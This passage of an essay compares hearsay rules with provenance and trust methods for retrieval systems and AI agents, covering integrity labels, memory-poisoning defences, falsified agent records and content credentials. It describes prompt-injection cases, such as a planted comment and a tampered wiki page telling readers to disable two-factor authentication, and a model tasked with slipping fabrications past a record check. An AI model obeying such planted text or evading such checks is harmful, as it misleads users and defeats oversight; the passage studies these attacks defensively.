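Working with statements still has an advantage over working with documents because, as the Supreme Court noted in *Williamson*, falsehood can be mixed with truth. With ideal scores, one version of ReliableRAG even became slightly more accurate on HotPotQA as the researchers added false documents. They suspect that it was picking out true statements from documents that were false overall.

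### Trusted publishers and the people they quote

Layered admissibility adds a restriction that none of these methods has. A publisher's good rating would cover its own statements but not those it quotes, just as the hospital's record-keeping didn't make the wife's words reliable.

Suppose a respected newspaper reports that an anonymous post on a local forum put the number of injured at 40. The newspaper's rating is a good reason to believe that the post exists and gives that number, but not that the number is correct. A list of trusted sites would admit the whole page. RA-RAG might extract "40" as the newspaper's answer and give it the newspaper's full weight. If the article adds that the reporter phoned the hospital, the rating is a good reason to believe the reporter's account of the call, and the system can then consider the hospital as a source.

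An official database of user-submitted reports fails in the same way, and its web address makes it look more trustworthy. If a product-safety agency lets anyone report an accident online, it can vouch that it received 300 reports of a heater catching fire, but not that there were 300 fires, because a competitor could have sent some of them and one angry owner could have sent three. Like the policeman's report in *Johnson v. Lutz*, the database is an official record of what outsiders volunteered. RA-RAG lets a designer define a source as narrowly as a single speaker, which would separate the agency from the people who write to it, but someone who has filed only one report has no track record to rate.

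An encyclopedia that cites a blog is a harder case, because it doesn't quote the blog. The article states in the encyclopedia's own words that an inventor was born in 1893, and cites the blog in a footnote. Read literally, the restriction would admit this as the publisher's own statement. Extending the restriction to everything a publisher took from somebody else would exclude nearly the whole encyclopedia, since encyclopedias report what other people have found out.

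American courts don't go that far. They admit market quotations, directories and similar compilations that the public or a profession generally relies on, without tracing each entry, partly because the compilers have a motive to stay accurate. A designer could treat an encyclopedia the same way, rating it by how often its claims turn out to be right, but withhold that rating from any claim whose only footnote leads to a source the system would otherwise reject. This seems to me the best version of the restriction, but it requires a system to identify who makes each claim and follow the footnotes. ReliableRAG separates the statements but scores them without considering who made them.

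### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Both cover web pages and tool outputs, but they give much firmer guidance on whether a model should *obey* such text than on whether it should *believe* it.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives quoted text, attachments and tool outputs "no authority by default", and a model must treat any instructions in them as information. This rule is part of OpenAI's chain of command, which ranks instructions by who gave them. Users can delegate some authority, for example by asking a coding assistant to work on a project whose files contain instructions for contributors. The model should then consider where the text came from. It should trust a file in the project's own folder more than one the user happened to download, and a web page picked at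 random "should not be trusted at all".

In context, that last phrase concerns which instructions to follow, though on its own it sounds like advice to disbelieve the web, which would make searching it pointless. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates, and neither summary mentions a change to this rule. The update of 18 August 2026 clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, so it does concern belief.

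Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of low-quality websites. A neighbouring sentence says that Claude should treat instructions in search results, documents or tool outputs as information rather than as commands to obey. This applies even to instructions from other copies of Claude working under its direction.

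The guidance on belief relies on classes of sources, but it doesn't list low-quality websites or explain how to recognise one. The omission is deliberate, at least as a general approach, because Askell and Carlsmith, the document's main authors, prefer judgment to strict rules. They reserve firm rules for cases such as severe errors or situations where flexibility would invite manipulation, and a rule against obeying web pages fits the latter well. A model also loses little by refusing to obey unknown sources, but it couldn't use the web if it refused to believe them.

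The boundary between orders and claims is not always clear. In one *Model Spec* example, a model has to decide whether a comment advertising a cryptocurrency is spam. The comment tells any language model reading it that it is definitely not spam. OpenAI categorizes this as a malicious instruction, although the words addressed to the model only make a false claim.

False claims can also make an agent act, even when a page contains no instructions. If a web page falsely states that a supplier has changed its bank account, an agent paying the supplier's invoice may send the money to a thief. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker deceives the target. A rule against following instructions in web pages gives only partial protection against such attacks.

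### Who loses when a system trusts categories

Trusting classes of sources puts any source that hasn't had a chance to earn a good rating at a disadvantage. A local newspaper may be the only one that sent a reporter to a factory fire, but an operator who drew up a national list has probably never heard of it. A new site has no record, and a newspaper for a linguistic minority may cover events that nobody else does, so a system can't compare its reports with others. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised topics similarly have too few references for cross-checking, and they suggest turning to experts.

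RA-RAG partly answers this complaint. It keeps going down the list until it has enough answers, so it will use an obscure source when better-known ones have no answer. The local newspaper has more trouble when the better-known sources do answer. Suppose its reporter correctly counted 15 injured while four national sites repeated the spokesperson's figure of 12. The newspaper loses the vote, and if the system uses that question to estimate reliability, the newspaper's rating falls even though its count was correct.

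Defenders of categories can reply that lists can have exceptions. The American hearsay rules have a provision for trustworthy statements that fit no category. An operator could similarly admit an unlisted page when independent evidence supports it, or let the model attribute the claim to the page without asserting it. Defenders can also argue that lists are predictable, a consideration that persuaded the federal drafters. A publisher left off a list can find out and ask to be added, but it can't easily challenge a model that gave its page less weight without telling anyone. I find this reply strong for an insurer's payment system but weak for a search tool, whose users often want pages that nobody thought to list.

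The other drawback is that trusted sites attract attackers. RA-RAG calculates its weights in advance, so if someone hacks a reliable account, the system goes on trusting it until the next update. Hwang and colleagues consider this uncommon but want ratings that update continuously. In another example from the *Model Spec*, a user explicitly tells the model to follow a company's internal wiki, but someone has tampered with the page so that it tells readers to turn off two-factor authentication. OpenAI wants the model to notice that this is odd and ask the user, so the model should still scrutinize what a trusted source says.

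Defenders of this approach correctly point out that breaking into a newspaper's website is much harder than registering a domain. But an attacker doesn't need to break in if the newspaper publishes readers' comments and sponsored articles at the same address, or if the trusted source is an encyclopedia that anyone can edit. Applying a publisher's rating only to its own statements would close many of these routes, so even an operator who just uses a list of approved sites has a reason to adopt that part of the courts' rule.

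## Labels that record where a claim came from

A publisher's rating helps only if the system can trace a claim to its publisher, and a model's summary of a page may not name the publisher. Computer-security engineers have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s. In information-flow control, every piece of data carries a label, and software copies that label onto anything a program derives from the data. An integrity label records how trusted the data's origin is. Integrity labels are the closest engineering counterpart of the courts' layered rule, because a claim can't gain trust just by passing through another program.

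### The lowest label wins

Kenneth Biba described the basic model in 1977, for American military computers that already labelled data by secrecy. Secrecy labels stop sensitive information from leaking out, while Biba's integrity labels stop untrustworthy information from corrupting data that people rely on. Every program and every file has an integrity level, and no program may change a file above its own level. Biba considered three rules for a program that wants to read a file below its level:

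- Under *strict integrity*, the program may not read the file.
- Under the *low-water mark* rule, the program may read the file, but its own level then falls to the file's.
- Under the *ring* rule, the program may read the file and keep its level, and its programmer must make sure that it checks what it reads.

Strict integrity is a form of exclusion. The ring rule works like the English civil courts, which let everything in and rely on the judge to weigh it carefully. The low-water mark rule lets the material in but limits what the reader may do afterwards. Labelling systems for AI agents mostly work this way, and the courts have no close equivalent.

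The calculation is a minimum. If a program combines n inputs, then

label(output) = min(label(input 1), ..., label(input n))

Biba proved that under the low-water mark rule, data at the end of a chain of programs and files never has a higher integrity level than the data at the start. Locke had made much the same point about testimony.

Suppose an insurer's system gives a label of 2 to its users and its own records, 1 to a news service it subscribes to, and 0 to the open web. The factory-fire chain then looks like this.

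| Item | Made from | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's question | Typed by the user | 2 |
| The second site's page | Fetched from the open web | 0 |
| The helper model's summary | Its instructions (2) and the page (0) | 0 |
| The main model's answer | The question (2) and the summary (0) | 0 |
| The entry for the insurer's database | The answer (0) | 0 |

If the database accepts only entries with a label of 2, the system rejects the number 12 however confident the answer sounds, and nobody has to judge whether 12 is plausible.

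The labels cover only the software steps in the chain, and a single 0 stands for the spokesperson, the reporter and the second site's writer. The minimum also doesn't depend on the chain's length, so a record that starts at 2 is still labeled 2 after passing through twenty trusted programs, even if each of them garbles one claim in ten.

Taking the minimum also means that checking a claim never raises its label. Suppose the main model compares the page with a hospital's admissions list, which has a label of 2, and they agree. The answer still gets 0, though an answer from the list alone would get 2. A usable system therefore needs a separate way to raise a label.

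*SPA* (2026) describes an agent system that also treats the reason for a step as one of its inputs. If an agent emails a hospital only because an untrusted page reported casualties, the email gets a low label even if the user wrote every word of it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a labelling system from Microsoft. FIDES treats anything from the public web as untrusted, and its policies can block consequential actions, such as sending an email, once untrusted text is in the agent's input. It is mainly meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a page to hijack the agent. With suitable policies, it stopped every such attack in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark. With enforcement on, an agent running GPT-4o completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent, because FIDES can keep untrusted results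 out of the agent's input until the agent needs them.

### How a claim loses its label

Many agents now keep notes between sessions. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways untrusted material in those notes can come to look trusted.

An agent's own summary can hide where a claim came from. Suppose an agent working for an insurer reads a web page and saves the note "factory fire: 12 injured". When someone asks it a week later to update the insurer's database, the note looks like something the agent knows, because nothing in it mentions the web page. A trusted tool can have the same effect by repeating outside text. If the agent runs the page through the insurer's translation service, the result comes from an approved tool, although a stranger supplied the content. Someone can also plant several items that agree, and a system that only counts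 items will treat them as confirmation.

Summaries often lose the source of a claim. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, had small open models condense what an agent had read into notes, without asking them to track sources. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, 96% to 100% of the notes presented outside material as the user's own history, an established procedure or something similar. Most of these errors had no immediate effect. With one model, 99% of the notes misrepresented their origin, but only 8% led to an unauthorised action in the test. A developer who checked only for harmful actions would have missed nearly all of the mislabelled notes.

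When a conversation outgrows a model's input limit, the software replaces the earlier part with a model-written summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 such replacements in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every time, the software put the summary where the user's message normally goes. A security program that works out the agent's permissions from the user's message will then treat the summary as the user's own words.

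Fei and colleagues also prove a limit on any program that sees text but has no other information about who wrote it. Let p be the probability that the program accepts a value from a genuine record, and q the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. Then

p − q ≤ d

where d measures how far the two kinds of text differ. It is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. If a forger copies the style and typical values of genuine records perfectly, d is 0, and the program must accept forgeries exactly as often as genuine records. A cleverer filter can't get round this, because it reads the same text. Information about the origin has to come from outside the text.

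### Labels set by the channel

Louck's remedy, published in June 2026, labels each item when it arrives, based on the channel it came through and not its wording. A web page that contains the words "confirmed by the bank" is therefore still labelled as a web page. Text from the user or an approved tool may authorise actions. The agent's own notes may inform it but not authorise anything. Outside material has no authority at all, though the agent can still show it to the user with its source.

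The minimum rule then deals with summaries and tools. A note based on an untrusted page stays untrusted, and a tool's output takes the lowest label among the inputs the agent passed to it, so nobody needs to see inside the tool. Before a consequential action, such as a payment, a small program makes these checks:

1. Identify the value that matters, such as the payee's account.
2. If no untrusted item supplied that value, allow the action.
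3. If one did, allow the action when at least two independent trusted parties confirm the value.
4. Otherwise, allow the action only if the user has freshly approved it.

Each approval works once, for one tool, value and amount, so nobody can reuse it for a different payment. To count as independent, the two parties must have separate identities, belong to separate organisations or administrative domains, and share no upstream data source. For the insurer, the hospital's admissions system and the fire service's incident log might qualify, but ten web pages would not, even if ten people wrote them separately.

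### Three theorems about a small model

Louck proves three results about a simplified version of this process that has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming parties. A program called a model checker explored every state this version can reach. The safety condition is that untrusted material never authorises a consequential action without two independent confirmations or fresh approval.

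- *Judging by content or by traceable ancestry is not enough.* If a check relies on an item's wording, or on a record of ancestry that paraphrasing can break, untrusted material can get past it. The checker found a three-step example: store an untrusted item, paraphrase it, act on it.
- *The label has to be set at the start.* Without labelling at the moment of storage, the system can reach an unsafe state.
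- *Labels fixed by origin are enough, given the two ways to raise them.* None of the 3,270 states that the system can reach is unsafe.

The third result is less surprising than it sounds, because the condition for acting is the same as the definition of safety. The proof also shows that no sequence of storing, paraphrasing and confirming can bypass that condition. The second result shows that this design needs labels when content is stored, but it doesn't show that every design does.

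For larger systems, the checker verified that each step preserves safety, and Louck argues by hand that the number of slots and sessions makes no difference. There is not yet a fully mechanical proof for systems of any size. All the guarantees assume that the first label is correct, so they don't cover a hospital database that someone has already tampered with.

### The benchmark

Louck also tested five defences on eight models from six companies. The table gives percentages.

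| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Attacks that disguised the origin | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed automatically |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Scoring the content | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Tracing ancestry | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Labels within one session | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Labels bound to origin | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

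The fourth row represents systems like FIDES, but the comparison puts them at a disadvantage because it assumes they treat everything in stored memory as clean. Louck wrote the decision rule for each row, so the table compares ideas more than finished products.

Louck's follow-up on three models is good evidence against relying on content. A language model scored each item for signs of malice, and Louck varied the score at which the system blocked it. The only setting that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action, and the strictest setting that blocked no legitimate action let 26% of the attacks through.

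Two further tests are relevant to the courts' rule. In the first, Louck removed the option of independent confirmation. Attacks still failed, but the agent completed 77% of legitimate tasks, down from 96%, which gives a rough idea of how much legitimate work is lost under a strict rule without exceptions. In the second, an attacker took over two trusted parties that shared an upstream source. Simply counting confirmations let 67% of these attacks succeed, while checking for the shared source stopped them all. When the two parties were independent, taking over both still worked 67% of the time, and requiring a third confirmation stopped it.

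### The memory firewall

Xu and colleagues' firewall, from July 2026, applies the minimum to each claim in a note separately, so a claim gets no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it. If a note combines a policy number the user confirmed with the casualty figure from the second site, the policy number keeps its high rank and the figure gets a low one. This resembles the Supreme Court's decision in *Williamson* to judge a confession remark by remark.

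The firewall ranks origins in six levels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, the user's history, confirmed by the user, and the system itself. External material is enough for actions that only read. Following a saved workflow requires support from the user's history, and changing a password, sending, buying or deleting requires the user's confirmation. Louck's scheme would let the insurer's two databases together authorise an entry, but under the firewall's policy only a recorded approval could authorise it.

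No unauthorised high-risk action passed the firewall in any test with intact records. On 3,680 pages adapted from a browser-security benchmark, a filter that looked for suspicious phrases let through 61% of the attacks. The firewall stopped them all and allowed every legitimate action, but each of those actions came with a recorded confirmation. The result therefore shows that the firewall allows approved actions, but not how often people would have to approve them.

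Readable hints about a note's origin did not replace the gate. When one small model ran without the gate, notes that kept these hints still led to unauthorised actions in 97% of the malicious test cases.

The firewall also depends on someone keeping complete and accurate records. When 20% of the records of origin were missing, it still stopped every attack but allowed only 81% of the legitimate actions. Forging 10% of the confirmations let 9% of the attacks succeed, and understating the risk of 10% of the actions let 11% of the attacks succeed.

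### How far this resembles a hearsay exception

Under both origin labels and the hearsay rule, accurate copying doesn't make a claim more trustworthy. The policeman's careful report in *Johnson v. Lutz* didn't make the bystanders reliable, and a trusted tool doesn't raise the label of a page it repeats. Fei and colleagues apply this to single fields, so the text of a document that somebody else wrote doesn't become trusted because a trusted tool returned it. The ways of raising a label also look like exceptions to the hearsay rule. The user's approval works much like the parties' agreement in English criminal trials, and the two trusted parties resemble the independent evidence that supported the anonymous call in the Mercedes case.

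But a hearsay exception usually depends on circumstances in which people tend to be truthful, such as when a patient wants the right treatment. A channel label records only how the data arrived. A bystander's careful account of the fire and a spammer's invention both get 0 because they come from the open web, while a typing error in a trusted database still gets 2.

The larger mismatch is that these systems govern an agent's actions rather than its answers. Louck leaves biased answers out of scope and reports that untrusted memories still influenced answers under every defence, including the new one. The gate protects the insurer's database, but if the injured worker's sister asked how many people were hurt, the agent could still give her the false figure of 12.

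A label could also control wording, as it did when Jiao and colleagues attached a model's own label to its summary. That label described the kind of evidence behind the claim, though, and a channel label would work less well because it would put the same caveat on nearly everything from the web.

### When almost everything is untrusted

Biba noticed that under the low-water mark rule, a program could become unable to do its work after reading the wrong file, and would have to start again. Early secrecy labels had the opposite problem. Someone writing a confidential report might check a word in an unclassified dictionary, and the dictionary would become confidential. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion". An agent that researches on the open web would soon carry the lowest label all the time, so its label would be useless for making decisions.

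Better system design can slow the spread. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated groups of agents working through tasks of 20 steps. They modelled secrecy labels, which spread in the same way, and the system had no means of lifting them. With five agents and four sensitive steps, the share of steps affected was about five percentage points higher when every message went through a central coordinator than when agents communicated directly. Dividing the work among more agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Even the best layout didn't prevent the spread, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need safe ways to lift labels. In *APPA* (2026), an agent's label only ever falls during a run, but it belongs to one branch of the work,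 which keeps the damage local.

Another option is to track more precisely which inputs a model used. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied model calls in programs from 2,103 groups of related code repositories and found that 12% to 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. Ordinary labelling still spreads labels from those inputs. The researchers' tool examines the model's attention, which determines how strongly each step draws on each part of the input. In one agent, the tool removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attack through. It is not guaranteed to catch every real influence, because an input that gets very little attention can still decide the output, as the researchers prove.

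*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES-style labels with a tracker called NeuroTaint on 140 cases where untrusted data had no influence. The labels raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. But in 14 cases designed to confuse a tracker with several sources on overlapping topics, NeuroTaint raised 14 false alarms and the labels raised nine. Another method passes on a label only if the data influenced the output. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), this method agrees with full tracking in at least 85% of cases but, unlike full tracking, does not guarantee that every influence is labelled.

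Precise tracking removes labels that spread by mistake, but the answer "12 were injured" keeps its label because that number did come from the page.

The best reply to the objection is that a system can restore trust in a single value without trusting the page it came from. Security researchers call this endorsement, and it applies only for a defined purpose. FIDES can have an isolated model read the page and return an answer in a fixed format, such as a whole number. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a second agent reads the untrusted material and returns a sealed value. The main agent can pass that value on without seeing it, so the main agent's label doesn't fall.

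These methods work well against hijacking, since a whole number can't contain instructions. They do nothing about hearsay, because 12 is a valid whole number even if the spokesperson miscounted. A designer who endorses a value because of its format has shown only that it is safe to handle.

Confirmation by two trusted parties is evidence that a claim is true. But once the hospital and the fire service have both given the figure 12, the insurer no longer needs the web page, except as a hint about where to look. The scheme also gives no weight to agreement among independent web pages, however strong that evidence is.

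Louck leaves open how often two independent trusted sources exist for routine actions. When they don't, the user has to approve the value, and Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests for confirmation lead to fatigue. An insurer could accept having to approve payments, which somebody should probably check anyway. Approval would make much less sense for a search tool, whose users usually ask because they don't know the answer and so have no basis for approving it.

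## Whether the chain can be traced, and at what cost

An integrity label of 0 covers everything that happened before a page reached the system, so a user can't tell from it whether the number 12 came from a hospital or a prankster. Someone has to trace the claim to find out. According to Premise 4, a system can check each layer with a bearable amount of work. The amount depends mostly on where the layer is. An operator runs the software steps and can record all of them. Other people control the spokesperson's count, the reporter's notes and the second site's rewrite, so a system has to infer what happened at those steps from whatever traces remain online.

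### Records inside the system

In the factory-fire example, a full record would contain the second site's page as the system fetched it, the helper model's summary and the main model's answer. Anyone who compared the page with the summary would see that "so far" was missing from the summary.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, surveyed 71 works on recording what agents do and tracing their claims to evidence. They distinguish the links in such a record by their source. Software can log that the main model received a summary, but a person or a model has to judge afterwards whether the summary supports the answer. Citations that the agent itself declares are the weakest links, because a model can cite a passage it never used. They also distinguish influence from support, since a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it.

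As of June 2026, none of the 26 benchmarks and datasets in the survey's catalogue tested the complete chain. A benchmark built to test citations, for example, rarely has an answer key for tool use or memory. The descriptions of the reviewed systems also did not establish that anyone had protected the records against later changes. The survey may have missed some work because Wang and colleagues followed citations from 15 chosen works instead of searching databases. No independent coder checked their ratings.

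### Who writes an agent's record

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. The harness usually also writes the record of the run. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in September, tested whether someone who was absent from a run can check the harness's record of it. It calls a record hearsay when only its own writer vouches for it. The railroad in *Palmer v. Hoffman* offered a similar record, its own engineer's account of the collision. The railroad had a lawsuit to win, however, while most of a harness's omissions are probably accidental.

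None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. The best three kept a log that software could add to but not rewrite, and one of these had a checksum. A hash chain is more elaborate. Each entry includes a code computed from the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. The researchers added a hash chain to a coding agent called aider, then made its harness falsify the record. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it invented a sentence. The hash chain passed as valid all 28 times, because it can reveal only changes made after the harness wrote the record.

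Records can also be incomplete without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent three, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call. It saved neither the reply nor the rejection, though every line it did save was true. SWE-agent dropped replies, for this or one other reason, in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5.

Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on 14 coding tasks to find out what a reader can detect from the records. Three models read the records and named the fault each run was meant to fix. They also quoted their evidence and stated whether anything besides the agent's own words supported it. A program then checked who had written each quoted passage. In a separate test, the models and a human panel looked for changes in 115 records, each with one entry removed, altered or invented.

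| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence with support beyond the agent's words | Overestimate of that support | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 18 points | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 41% | 55 points | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48% | 46 points | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 tasks | not tested | not tested | 37% | 10% |

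The records were useful, since no model could name the fault in more than 17% of runs from the final code alone. But the models were poor at judging whether the records had been altered. Gemini caught the most alterations, but only by also suspecting two in five clean records. The alterations were designed to be subtle, so readers would probably catch more of the clumsy ones.

To fix this, a separate program kept a ledger of the harness's traffic with the model and its actions on the computer, the two points a harness can't avoid. Another program then compared the ledger with the harness's own record. Anything found only in the ledger had been omitted from the record, and anything found only in the record had been invented or changed.

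In 84 runs with GPT-5.5, under rules the researchers had fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. It reported missing replies in 15 of the clean records, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those replies. In an earlier test, it caught 109 of 115 alterations. The false-alarm rate in that test is harder to interpret, because the program flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exemptions named beforehand and only one after the researchers extended them.

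They also gave a model the rules and asked it to get fabrications past the check. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record passed. After a one-line fix, the check stopped all 50 attempts in a second round.

The hardest case was a harness that changed a failed test to a pass before the result reached either the model or the record. The log of model traffic then contained the same false result as the record, so it could not serve as an independent check. The log of the computer's processes still had the test's exit code, a number that signals failure, and revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

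This protection adds little overhead. The ledger needs only 1.08 times the space of the records it checks, although the researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much space because it kept every rewritten file. Each record format also needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines of code. The design assumes the operator is honest, because an operator could rewrite the ledger, but the model provider's own copies of 708 calls matched the ledger exactly. The tests covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes, so a research agent that runs for hours could have problems that didn't appear in them.

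In the fire example, a ledger would show that the helper model received "12 injured so far" and returned "12 injured", but not how the second site got the number.

### Following a claim across the web

Nobody keeps a record of which web pages were copied from which, so a system has to infer this from links, quotations, dates and similar wording, each of which can mislead. A site that rewrites an article may link to that article, to another rewrite, or to nothing. Searching for an exact quotation fails if someone has shortened or translated it. The earliest date may belong to a copy, because publishers sometimes put a new date on an old page. If two pages share an unusual phrase, one may be copied from the other, or both may be based on the same press release.

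A matching number is especially weak evidence of where a claim came from. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested whether a program could confirm the sources of numbers in papers written by AI research agents. A program that only looked for a matching value accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that had the wrong source or none. A stricter checker certified 85 of 211 numbers, 78 of them (92%) correctly, but it achieved this accuracy by leaving many traceable numbers uncertified. Requiring certification would therefore be fairly safe but would discard a lot of good material.

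No general benchmark seems to measure how often a system can trace an ordinary web claim to its origin. The best evidence comes from ten of the 20 real cases of circular reporting that Jiao and colleagues assembled. One was the claim that Amelia Bedelia, a character in children's books, had her origins in Cameroon. In all ten, Wikipedia's edit history and web archives showed that the claim began with an unsourced edit and that every page repeating it came later. In six, the Wikipedia article later cited pages that had repeated its own claim. One original edit carried a "citation needed" flag, which the copies dropped.

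Finding the origin did not always help. GPT-4o-mini presented seven of the ten claims as established whether it saw only the repeating pages or also the original unsourced edit, which it treated as one more page that agreed. Claude Opus, shown the same edit, presented none that way. As in the full set, GPT-4o-mini did much better with a page that explained where the claim had come from. A weaker model apparently needs an explanation of what the origin implies, although such models follow a wrong explanation just as readily. Wikipedia is also unusually easy to trace because it keeps every edit, whereas most websites overwrite the old page.

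### What a signature proves

Anyone can type "the hospital confirmed the figure" on a web page. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* therefore distinguishes claimed provenance, which is the origin stated in a text, from authenticated provenance, which someone establishes outside the text. A cryptographic signature can authenticate the origin because a forger who copies the hospital's style still lacks its secret key.

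The main standard for signing web content comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google and OpenAI. A C2PA credential is a signed list of statements about a file's origin and edits, bound to that file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the specifications' only security claims are that checking software can detect tampering with the credential and changes to certain parts of the file. *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), from IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, states that credentials don't show whether the content is true. If the newspaper signed its article about the fire, the signature would show whether someone had later changed the figure from 12 to 20, but not whether the spokesperson had left out the firefighters.

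Credentials have worked for plain text only recently, with version 2.3 of the standard, which C2PA (2026) announced in February. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, explain that the scheme turns the credential into invisible characters inside the text. An exact copy may keep those characters, but a rewrite is new text, so the second site's version of the article would not inherit the newspaper's credential. Signatures therefore help least with restatements and most with copies, which add no layer.

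Content credentials are also rare. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), which checks photographs on news sites every month, found them on 0.54% of 7,350 images from 477 sites in November. That was more than double the share in July, when IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) counted 15 among 6,845 images. All 15 used certificates from OpenAI, Adobe, Canva or IPTC itself, and none used a newspaper's. There appears to be no comparable count for text, where credentials are probably even rarer because support is newer.

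A missing credential is little reason to distrust a document today. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that signing is optional and that screenshots and most uploads strip credentials. IPTC hopes that a missing credential will eventually be a reason for distrust, but a system that applied that rule now would distrust nearly the whole web.

To protect sources and staff, IPTC advises newspapers to delete all earlier credentials before publishing and add their own, which also removes part of the chain. The newspaper then stands behind the whole article, but the record of who supplied a photograph is lost. American courts also stop at a speaker they trust, but they have a reason for that trust. IPTC adds an organisation to its list of verified publishers after confirming that it publishes news, without judging its quality. A certificate for signing as a publisher costs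 from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a year, and fitting it into a newsroom's software usually costs more. The local newspaper that counted the injured correctly may not think it worth the money.

Readers may still read too much into a credential. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, showed news previews to 6,114 people and found that provenance labels made the images more credible and increased trust in the news source. That is reasonable if readers take the label to mean that nobody has tampered with the picture, but not if they take it to mean that the story is right. A false credential could also lead readers to distrust a real image. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes an attack in which someone signs a real photograph as synthetic.

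Watermarks could fill one gap by showing whether a program wrote the second site's page. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* covers the marking of AI-generated text and, according to IPTC (2026), also commits AI companies to preserving existing metadata marks where feasible when their systems transform content. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that its recent models put an invisible watermark in their text. A detected mark shows only that Claude may have processed the text, perhaps to translate or proofread what a person wrote, and a missing mark shows nothing. Only selected organisations can use the detector so far, so an ordinary retrieval system couldn't check the second site's page with it.

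### Leaving the page

Professional fact-checkers often use lateral reading instead of following a chain link by link. They leave a page to check its publisher and claims against other sources. In the fire example, a lateral reader might search for the second site's name, learn that it rewrites other outlets' stories, and then look for the hospital's figure. If the hospital has published one, the reader doesn't need to trace the spokesperson's number.

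AI systems are better at searching than at deciding what to search for. *Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness* (Zhang, 2026) describes a 2025 competition to build systems that help readers judge news articles. Experts first researched the articles and listed the questions a careful reader should ask, weighted by importance. On average, the best system covered only about a third of these questions. Once a system had a useful question, finding documents was no longer the main obstacle. In an earlier comparison, models' lists of questions were less varied than the experts' lists and overlapped little with them. These results measure agreement with experts, so a model may have asked good questions that earned no credit.

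Requiring a check of every layer would help here by giving the model a ready-made list of questions. But because the list is always the same, it would cover whether the reporter quoted the spokesperson correctly and not whether "injured" included people who had only inhaled smoke.

### Seventy-two checks

Suppose an answer makes eight claims and the system finds three pages for each. Each page has three layers: a spokesperson's statement, a reporter's article about it, and a rewrite of the article. Vetting every layer of every page takes 72 checks (8 × 3 × 3).

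If all three pages supporting a claim are rewrites of the same article, they share two of their three layers, the original statement and the article. A system that groups pages by origin can check those two layers once and each rewrite separately. It could do even less checking by reading the article and ignoring the rewrites, which add no evidence of their own.

| Method | Calculation | Checks |
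| --- | --- | --- |
| Check every layer of every page | 8 × 3 × 3 | 72 |
| Check shared layers once | 8 × (1 + 1 + 3) | 40 |
| Use the article instead of the rewrites | 8 × 2 | 16 |

Fewer checks also mean fewer false rejections. If a check wrongly rejects a sound layer one time in twenty, 72 checks of sound layers would produce 3.6 false rejections on average, and 16 would produce 0.8.

Grouping also takes work. Comparing three pages in pairs takes three comparisons per claim, or 24 for the whole answer, though a small model trained to judge whether sources are independent could probably do this with little compute. Grouping saves fewer checks when fewer pages share an origin. If three of the eight claims each have three separate origins, those claims need nine checks each and the other five need two each, for a total of 37. The strict rule would then use 27 of its 37 checks on the claims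 that already have the best support, since independent agreement is itself strong evidence.

The count also gives every check equal weight. Comparing a rewrite with an article might cost a fraction of a cent, but finding out whether the spokesperson counted only employees might take a telephone call, and more computing power won't help if nobody answers.

### When a check is worth its cost

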